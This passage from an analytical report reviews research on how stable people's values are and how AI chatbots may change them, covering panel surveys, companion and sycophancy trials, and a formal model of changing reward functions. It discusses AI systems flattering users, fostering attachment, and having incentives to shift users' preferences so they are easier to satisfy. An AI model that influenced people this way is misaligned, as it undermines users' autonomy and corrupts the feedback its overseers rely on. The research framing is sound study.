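The estimate depends on three assumptions. The errors must be independent of one another, they must be equally common in every session, and nobody's preference may really change within a session. Each of these can easily fail:

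- People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. If the error rate is really 7% and memory hides part of it, errors alone explain 13% of the differences between sessions, and c falls to 2.7%.
- People may get careless. If the error rate is 5% in the first session and 10% in the second, errors explain 14% of the differences, and c falls to 1.4%. Researchers can detect this by comparing the repeats within each session.
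- People may make up their minds during a session. The calculation then treats a real change as error, so c comes out too low.

A passing mood also violates the first assumption. Someone who feels harsh towards drinkers on Tuesday may answer a repeated question harshly both times that day and mildly both times on Friday. The calculation counts this as a changed preference, although the person may be harsh again the following week. With only two sessions, researchers cannot tell a mood from a lasting change.

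### What a third measurement adds

Sociologists have used a third measurement to deal with this problem. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. They used data from three groups of people, each interviewed three times at intervals of about two years between 2006 and 2014.

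Suppose someone answers yes in the first interview and no in the second. If their view is settled and one of these answers was a slip or a mood, the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. If they have changed their mind for good, it should match the second. Kiley and Vaisey express this as an equation that predicts the third answer, y₃, from the two before it:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

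Here β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second. The value of φ is 0.5 if the two are equally informative, as they would be if people always returned to a settled view, and closer to 1 if changes tend to last. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of these changes were mistakes or passing moods, about 129 people should have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. Using the same method, they found that less than 1% of people changed their answer lastingly over two years on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. They found no evidence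 of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions.

The true rates are probably about twice as high. Suppose x of the 257 people changed for good. All of them kept the new answer, and so did half of the others by chance. Since 147 people kept the new answer, x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. If the same correction applies to the other questions, lasting change was still less than 2% on most of them and no more than 10% on any.

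Among the questions that did show lasting change, confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. Almost all of the evidence for this came from the group first interviewed before the change of president in 2009 and interviewed again after it. They were judging a different government the second time, so their values need not have changed. By contrast, all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions and the subject was constantly in the news. For 22 questions, the amount of lasting change depended on age, and in most of these it was concentrated among younger adults.

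Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the movement and φ doesn't reflect it. The study is therefore better evidence of whether individuals change relative to one another than of whether the whole population is moving.

A second analysis of the same survey had similar results. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared several models of all three answers, separately for each question and each group of people. Models of settled views fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and models of lasting change in 16%, with the rest unclear. Lasting change fitted better in every group for only three questions, which asked whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home and went to bars. Changes in such habits and possessions tend to last even without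 any new conviction.

### Values over decades

Four years may be too short to judge how far people change. Lersch (2023) argues in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* that the finding of stability comes from short surveys and conflicts with growing evidence from long ones, in which attitudes and values change after major life transitions. He proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but people continue to adapt.

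Small rates of change add up over time, which helps reconcile the two findings. If 1.6% of people permanently change their view on a question every two years, about 9% will have changed it at least once after 12 years and about 28% after 40. A survey that followed the same people for only a few years would find almost no change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers reached different conclusions because they tested whether people change instead of how much.

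Long surveys find that some of adults' values change over time, but not all. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. They came to value security and independence more, and power and stimulation less, while the importance they placed on achievement and conformity was stable. Most of the change occurred among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. Values also differed clearly between generations. For example, Millennials valued pleasure more than any older generation did.

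Long studies of people's values are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports only two earlier studies that cover most of adult life, one that followed Germans for 18 years and another that followed Germans for 26. Most of the others lasted between three months and three years and used convenience samples.

A society's values can change even if no adult changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. If 2% of a country's adults are replaced each year, and the new adults are 40 percentage points more likely to support some policy than the people they replace, support rises by 0.8 points a year, or 8 points in a decade. Over a lifetime, the change can be large. In 1972, more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, the view was so rare that the General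 Social Survey stopped asking about it.

Individual change and generational replacement can also produce similar trends at the same time. American opinion on gay marriage and legal marijuana both shifted considerably in the early 21st century. According to Kiley and Vaisey, many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while the change on marijuana came mostly from generational replacement. A personal assistant's older users therefore probably still hold their earlier views on marijuana, but may have changed their views on gay marriage.

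### What this means for a model replaced within months

At 1.6% every two years, about 0.4% of people would permanently change their view on a given question during the six months a model version might stay in use. This is far smaller than the error in the worked example, where two answers given minutes apart differed 9.5% of the time. A developer who collected new ratings every six months and treated every difference as a change in values would mostly be measuring noise.

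When people have settled views on a question, asking it several times initially would improve the target much more than asking it again later. If people make independent mistakes 5% of the time, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error to about 0.7%. Repeats are less useful when people have no settled view. Averaging someone's ratings of "Hi there!" gives a more precise result than a single rating, but it doesn't measure anything they care about.

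People's circumstances, by contrast, can change a lot within days. The user who lost her job needs gentler advice now, and her assistant can give it without being retrained if she tells it what happened. But if its memory stores only "prefers gentle advice", without the reason, it may stay gentle long after she has found work.

The more detailed an assistant's profile of a person is, the more likely some part of it is to become outdated, even if each of the person's views rarely changes. Suppose a profile covers 100 views, each with a 0.4% chance of changing permanently within six months. If the changes are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one view in the profile will be out of date by the end of that period.

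Averages also hide sudden changes. Confidence in the government can shift when a new president takes office, and a long public campaign can change many people's minds on one subject without changing their other views. To catch such changes, a developer would do better to recheck the topics in the news than to remeasure everything on a fixed schedule.

Generational replacement is too slow to matter while one version is in use, but it can matter for anything carried over from one version to the next. If a developer trains successive models on the same set of ratings for ten years, even a model that is a few weeks old would be trained toward preferences that are a decade out of date. In the example above, it would be 8 points behind the public on that policy.

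Researchers have little evidence on how preferences and values change over periods between a few days and two years, the range in which most model versions are released and replaced. In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021) used interviews three months apart to build on Kiley and Vaisey's work, and noted that change is less likely over such a short time. The General Social Survey interviews ended in 2014, so the low rates of change were measured in people who were not talking to chatbots every day.

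## How using AI changes people's preferences and values

Regular conversations with an AI system could make people change their views more often than Americans did between 2006 and 2014. An induced change is a change in someone's preferences or values that the system causes. To show that one has happened, researchers need a comparison group, ideally people randomly assigned to a different system or to none.

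### Mood, habit, belief, preference and value

Imagine a woman who talks to an assistant every evening about whether to leave her job. After a few weeks she might have changed in several ways:

- Her mood may be better, at least for an hour after each conversation.
- She may have got into the habit of opening the app instead of ringing her sister.
- She may believe that freelancers in her field earn good money.
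- She may prefer freelancing to her current job.
- She may value independence more than security, in her friendships and her savings as well as at work.

A preference can change without any change in values. If someone wants to freelance only because an AI assistant overstated the pay, learning the true figures should change their mind back. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as guiding principles that apply across situations, unlike preferences about one particular case. To find a change in values, researchers therefore have to ask people about several situations, and ask again later to rule out a passing mood. Most studies of AI users measure mood, habits or beliefs, and a few measure preferences.

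### Loneliness and mood

Randomised comparisons lasting three weeks or more have found no clear effect of chatbots on loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show the effect of using one compared with not using one.

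Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had, but heavy use may not have been the cause. The researchers controlled for initial loneliness, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also used the chatbot more. By contrast, in the seven-day study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness. They too chose how much to write, so the extra messages may not have caused the larger fall.

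In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14, but not on day 21.

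These null results are only weak evidence of no effect. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). A much larger trial, described below, found effects of about that size. Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the chatbot group, where people who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported a larger effect on their relationships, usually for the better. But the trial did not assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so both answers may reflect general enthusiasm for the chatbot.

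People's mood often improves straight after a conversation with a chatbot. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a support chatbot for 14 days. Participants felt better after guided conversations, though the study had no comparison group. Such gains may not last. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which AI support reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

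### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people for their reactions after every conversation, which shows how those reactions developed. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They made five versions of the model, ranging from cold to warm, by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, much as Lu and colleagues did with the assistant axis. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The warmest joked, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and varied whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

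In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet those with the friendly versions were, on average, 6 points sadder when their conversations ended. Sadness increased over the month in every group, and slightly faster in this one, but the researchers found that most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The increase may therefore have been more a reaction to the approaching end than a sign of attachment growing week by week.

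Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 other people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares relationship-seeking versions with relationship-avoiding ones in each study.

| Outcome | After a month of conversations | A month after one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points out of 100 | +1.3, not significant |
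| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 points out of 100 | +0.9, not significant |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | no significant effect |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | no significant effect |

The first row is probably the best evidence so far of an induced change in a preference. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people who already wanted an AI companion ended up with the friendlier versions, and the analysis also accounts for what people intended before the trial. However, the trial measured participants' intentions and did not track what they bought or did over the following year. The second row is a change in belief that extended from a single chatbot to AI in general, although most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

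The two columns are harder to compare with each other because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so differences could partly reflect who took part in each. The same caution applies to a test in which participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did so. Kirk and colleagues describe this as twice as likely as after one conversation, but their figure is a doubling of the odds, which implies that the share rose from about 28%.

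The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting rose or fell during the month. For 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence forming. This figure means little by itself, because roughly a quarter of people would fall into each of the four groups if both trends were pure noise. The comparison between versions is more informative, and implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. That test was one-sided (p = 0.025), and a two-sided test would have put the result right at the usual threshold for significance.

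*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) also lasted four weeks, but it was not a controlled trial. In it, 110 people who already used Replika or Character.ai talked to a plain chatbot once a week. The researchers compared their ratings of this chatbot with the ratings they had given their own companion beforehand. Attachment ratings differed by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale in the first week, 0.79 in the second and 0.24 in the fourth. On most of the other measures, the gap also widened in the second week and narrowed afterwards.

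Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a relationship developing within a month. But the gap in attachment was almost as small in the first week as in the last, so attachment mostly dipped and then recovered. Only 84 people were left by the fourth week, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The first week's result also suggests that people bring expectations from one AI system to the next. A study that recruits experienced users may therefore measure the effects of products they used before the study began.

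### Whom people ask for advice

Flattery could also affect what people want from each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 US adults in four groups. People in three of the groups were asked to have 12 conversations with GPT-4o about personal problems, and about 84% of them completed all 12. The researchers set up the chatbot to flatter one group, stay neutral with another and challenge the third. The fourth group only answered surveys at the start and end.

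People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family rather than to their assigned chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among people assigned the flattering version than among those assigned the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted throughout the three weeks, with no sign that it kept growing.

This may not be a change in what people want. They may always have wanted to feel understood, and judged that the flattering chatbot was good at making them feel that way. The measure can't rule this out, because it covered only the particular chatbot each person had used. The question before the trial was about AI chatbots in general, so there is no exact baseline for comparison.

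Another result is harder to explain in this way. People who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), even though those interactions did not involve a chatbot. They spent about as much time with others as before, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their perception of the interactions had changed. Perhaps using a chatbot that always seemed understanding had raised their standards for friends. If so, the chatbot changed a preference, though the effect was small and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory.

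Compared with the neutral version, flattery had no significant effect on how well people felt other humans understood them, on their intellectual humility, or on whether they rated themselves above the average person. The main effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks or those who already trusted AI advice. The study compared two chatbots, so it measured the effect of flattery rather than of using AI as such. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Flattery was most likely to matter in these cases, so the effects could be smaller in ordinary use.

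Opinions on politics and conflict are closer to values. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering model made people's political views more extreme, or made them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. These experiments don't show whether the changes would last through a month of discussing the same issues with family.

### Evidence from real conversations

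In trials, researchers decide what people talk about and how often. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, instead examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to lose their independent judgment. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones for three risks. A user might form false beliefs about reality, hand moral judgments over to the assistant, or let it make decisions and take actions that ought to express the user's own values.

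Severe risks were rare, and the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the messages it drafted almost word for word.

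The 8% figure depends on how the model separated mild from moderate risk. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every mild case as moderate would also pass that check.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, since a risky conversation does not necessarily change the user. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality. In 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which users had made moral judgments that conflicted with their own values.

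That last result is weak evidence that users' values stay the same, because one of the main signs the method relies on is regret, and people who regret a message still have the values it went against. Someone whose values had really changed would probably be content with the message, and nothing in the conversation would look wrong, so the method is best at finding people whose values have not changed.

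The researchers also studied a different set of conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk seemed to rise over the year, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

Sharma and colleagues say that the data don't support blaming the new models for the rise in risky conversations. One alternative is that different people began leaving ratings. If more of the rated conversations were about relationships and fewer about software, the share of risky ones would rise even if neither the model nor any individual user behaved differently. People may also have come to trust AI more, perhaps because their friends did.

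The researchers also analysed each conversation separately to protect users' privacy, so they can't tell whether the same people became more dependent during the year or whether people already inclined to depend on an assistant joined later. To find out, someone would have to follow individual users, with their consent, and ask them what they valued before they started using an assistant.

### How models and people could shape each other

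Effects on individual users could add up if later models learn from the people whom earlier models influenced. The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on text that people have written and on their ratings of its answers.
2. People ask the model for information and advice, and some of them adopt what it tells them.
3. When these people write something or rate new answers, they partly repeat what they took from the model.
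4. The developer trains the next model on this material.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident in false beliefs, a result it calls lock-in. In its mathematical model, lock-in has two causes, the loop itself and people's excessive trust in the AI's output.

A simplified calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose the available evidence makes a false claim look 60% likely, which is odds of 3 to 2. A model trained on what people write gives the same odds. If people treat its answer as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 3/2 again and get 9 to 4, or 69%. The next model learns this higher confidence from them. If they again treat its answer as independent, the odds become 81 to 16, or 84%, and another round takes them to 96%. Their confidence rises even though they have no new evidence. People who recognised that the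 model's answer reflected their own views would have stayed at 60%.

With values, there is no such independent evidence to count twice, but the loop could still make them less varied. Suppose 40% of people put independence before security and the rest do the opposite. The model always gives the majority's answer, and with each new model a random tenth of people adopt it. The minority then shrinks by a tenth each time, from 40% to 36% after one model and about 14% after ten. If the model instead gave each answer as often as people hold it, the minority would stay at 40% on average. The loop therefore narrows opinion only when something biases it, such as a model giving the most common view more often than people hold it.

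Influences from outside the loop also limit the effect. If another tenth of people think the question through for themselves after each new model, and 40% of them choose independence, the minority settles at about 21% instead of disappearing. Simulations of lock-in depend on assumptions like these. The paper's simulations show how a loop can reduce the diversity of knowledge and values, and that diversity begins to fall well before lock-in, but they can't establish how strongly real people follow real models.

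The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They found that the variety of concepts in these conversations fell around the release of new model versions, which they describe as partial support for the hypothesis. There are at least two other explanations. A new version may attract different users or tasks, and a larger share of coding questions, for instance, could reduce the variety of concepts without changing what anyone thinks. A new version may also steer conversations towards fewer subjects from its first day, before it has had time to influence its users. Even if people did come to discuss a narrower range of subjects with chatbots, this would not show that their values had become more alike.

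Researchers have studied the separate steps of the loop more than the loop as a whole. The first step is the best established, since developers train on people's ratings, and several findings suggest that these ratings favour the kinds of answers that influence people. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. The next section covers a formal result that a system that learns from approval may have an incentive to change what people approve of.

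Single ratings can also mislead a developer about what people will want later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly versions had an 11-point advantage after people's first conversation, but only a 4-point advantage a few weeks later. Training on first impressions would therefore make models friendlier than people prefer after using them for a while. People who use those models may then want more models like them, since relationship-seeking versions increased people's intention to seek AI companions.

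Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The loop could have produced this trend, but companies may also have decided that a friendlier product would sell better, without any change in their users. To show that the loop was responsible, researchers would need evidence that using one model changed people's ratings, and that those ratings then led the developer to train a different model. None of the studies above connects these steps.

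### What the trials have not measured

None of these trials reports results on a validated scale of values, such as a questionnaire on how important security, independence and achievement are to a person. Suitable measures exist, since Leijen and colleagues followed such values for 12 years in the Netherlands. The closest result from the trials is probably the null result for intellectual humility. Wanting an AI companion is a preference about one kind of product, and thinking that AI is conscious is a belief, so neither is a value in this sense.

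The longest of the trials lasted four weeks, and people normally change their minds much more slowly than that. In the General Social Survey, about 1.6% of people permanently changed their view on abortion after rape within two years, or roughly 0.06% every four weeks. If using a chatbot doubled that rate, a four-week trial with 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users would include, on average, less than one additional person who had changed their view, which is too few to detect among ordinary mistakes in people's answers. Over 40 years, however, the doubled rate would raise the share of people who had changed their view at least once from about 28% to 48%. A short trial could detect a different kind of effect, where most people's values shift slightly in the same direction, but only if it used a detailed scale.

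The models in these trials are also older than those most people use now. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT during that period. Newer models may flatter people less, or be better at making them feel understood.

Little is known about whether the effects last after people stop using a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues took their final measurements at the end of the month of conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues took theirs at the end of three weeks. Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants again four weeks after the trial, and 133 of the 155 answered questions about their social lives, their wish for company and whether they still used the chatbot. But the one significant difference between their groups had disappeared by day 21, so the follow-up could reveal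 a delayed effect but not whether an existing one lasted. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people who had a single conversation showed no significant effects a month later, but this doesn't show how long the effects of twenty conversations would last.

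## Which preferences should count when preferences change

When a person's preferences change, an assistant's developer has to choose between the old and the new. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. The choice is harder if the assistant caused the change, for example by soothing Alice's worries because it had learned that this satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well.

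### A decision model in which preferences can change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action, which leads to a new state with a certain probability. A reward function gives each step a number. The system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. The reward function represents what people want, and it never changes.

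Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each one, written θ, includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from s and θ.
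- R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ, so there is one for every θ.

Because θ′ can depend on the action, the system can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can have several values. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have. The mathematics then doesn't determine what the system should do, and somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

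They define a policy as influencing a person if it changes how the person's cognitive state is likely to develop, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

### A two-step example

Suppose an assistant can follow one of two plans. "Serve" gives the user what they already want without changing their preferences. "Shift" changes the user's preferences before the second step.

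| Plan | Value by the original preferences | Value by the new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Shift | 3 + 1 = 4 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

If the user's current preferences count at each step, shift narrowly wins, with 3 + 10 = 13 against 12 for serve. If the initial preferences count throughout, serve wins by 12 to 4. If the final preferences count, shift wins by 18 to 12, because shift leaves the user with the new preferences, while serve leaves the original ones in place. The 8 in the table is the value that a user with the new preferences would give serve. These three comparisons don't use it, but some of the other answers below do.

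All of this assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If shift only made the user rate more generously, giving everything twice as many points, then shift's values under the new preferences, corrected for the doubling, would be 4 + 5. Serve would then win by 12 to 8 on current preferences and by 12 to 9 on final ones. A system that learns only from ratings can't tell whether higher ratings mean that the user is happier or just rates more generously.

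### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give a system. The table applies each to the example, assuming that doing nothing doesn't change the user's preferences and is worth 0 under either set.

| Objective | What counts | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The preferences held at each step | Shift, 13 to 12 | It can pay to change people so that they are easier to satisfy |
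| Final reward | The preferences held at the end | Shift, 18 to 12 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The preferences held at the start | Serve, 12 to 4 | People can't benefit from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Serve, 12 to 4 | The system gets no credit for helping people improve on that course |
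| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, with a ban on influencing them | Serve, because shift breaks the ban | The ban may leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current preferences | Serve, 6 to 3 | Delayed harm doesn't count |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Serve if that is the original set, shift if it is the new one | The designer has to choose the set |
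| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences must rate the plan at least as high as inaction, and no other such plan may be better by one set without being worse by another | Either plan | Often only inaction qualifies |

Kanwal and Tran reject ParetoUD as too conservative, since it would often recommend doing nothing. The example shows that it can also be too permissive. It rules out systems that are worse for people than no system, but it can allow one that is much worse for them than an available alternative. Here it allows shift because 4 is better than 0, even though the original user could have had 12.

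Objectives that ignore changes in preferences can still reward a system for causing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences will push him into poetry. When he then comes to hate being a poet, the assistant keeps encouraging him, because only his initial preferences count.

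### When changing people pays

With real-time reward, a system that plans further ahead can have a stronger incentive to change someone's preferences. In the two-step example, shift scores 3 against the alternative's 6 if only the first step counts, but it is ahead by 1 after two steps. If every later step resembles the second, its lead grows by 4 per step and reaches 33 after ten steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences, and an action that irreversibly switches the person from one to the other. If the system plans far enough ahead and can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could without it, every optimal policy makes the switch. This holds however much reward the system loses at first, because the loss occurs only once.

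Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will show it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the real-time reward and final reward objectives. Using reinforcement learning to train a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore score well by persuading the rater that it is good, and they see flattery by language models as consistent with this.

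The theorem is about optimal policies, which training may not find. A system also can't learn influence that takes more steps than its training covers, so a language model trained on single replies has had little chance to learn to change someone over several weeks. Training on long conversations would give it that chance. But a system can influence people without any incentive to do so. The relationship-seeking chatbots in the previous section made people more interested in AI companions, although nobody had trained them to do that.

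Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. They use small invented examples to show that each objective can fail, but these don't show how often it would. Nor do they rule out a better ninth objective. The problems arise even though the examples assume that the system has exact information about what people want and how this will change. Real systems have much less information, but better measurement alone would not resolve the ambiguity about which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without a general theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

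### Following earlier preferences

The case for following earlier preferences is clearest when the person has asked for this. Alice told her assistant to refuse later requests because she expected to be tempted, and an assistant that gives in to the first such request is useless to her. Following earlier preferences also guards against induced change. If a developer scores an assistant against preferences recorded before the person first used it, the assistant can't have influenced those preferences. It may still change the person, as in the poet's case, but it can't improve its score by changing what the person approves of.

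However, random error stays in the target for as long as the developer uses that target. If a user pressed the wrong button on the first day, an assistant that never updates will act on that mistake for years. This makes it especially important to repeat questions at the start, as recommended earlier.

Holding to people's initial preferences is much less attractive when they have good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a user of a therapy chatbot who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that holds to his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

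People also cannot judge some changes beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not otherwise have known and changes who they are. Having a child is her best-known example. Tomašev and colleagues draw on her work to argue that anchoring people to their current values may prevent such experiences, through which values often change.

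In their simulations, they suddenly changed the environment that people's values were supposed to adapt to. People whose assistants pulled them weakly towards their past values had a difficult period and then recovered quickly. When the pull was five times as strong, people remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants, which is the trust trap described earlier. Recovery took especially long when assistants with a strong pull also updated slowly, and faster updating greatly reduced the delay. But the simulated assistants observed their users' values without error, so the results don't show how fast an assistant should update when some apparent changes are mistakes.

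### Following the latest preferences

Adults are normally free to change their minds without explaining why. An assistant that respects this will order Alice's fast food, perhaps after reminding her of what she said before. Following the latest preferences also means the developer doesn't have to decide whether her new wish is better than the old one.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) turns this answer into a training method. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses so that the preferred response becomes more likely. In the standard version, a comparison from three years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. The new method multiplies each comparison's contribution by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the current time step, t is the step at which someone made the comparison, and γ is a number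 between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison counts about half as much as one made 14 steps later. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes standard direct preference optimisation.

They tested it on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with artificial changes in preferences. In one test, the answers to questions about global issues gradually shifted from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final preferences correctly in over 60% of cases, compared with about 55% for the ordinary method. The advantage reached 20% in tests where most preferences reversed shortly before the end. When preferences didn't change, the two methods performed equally well. These results show that the method works if the newest data are the most relevant, but not that real people's preferences change in this way, because none of the data followed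 the same people over time.

Discounting old data makes a model more sensitive to noise. For a simple average over 100 equally sized time steps, a γ of 0.95 leaves about as much information as 39 steps with equal weights, so random error grows by about 60%. The best γ therefore depends on how fast people change. The theory of Son and colleagues sets it at

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and T is the number of time steps. With 100 steps, γ is 0.9 if B/d is 1, and 0.95 if B/d is 0.25. The developer has to know B in advance, and nobody has measured it for users of AI assistants. The General Social Survey's low rates of lasting change suggest that, for settled views, a developer should discount old data only slightly.

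*Moral Change or Noise?* recommends different methods depending on why the preferences in the data change. Reweighting could suit legitimate changes, and training methods that tolerate errors in feedback suit random inconsistency. A developer who can't tell legitimate change from random inconsistency has no good basis for choosing between the methods.

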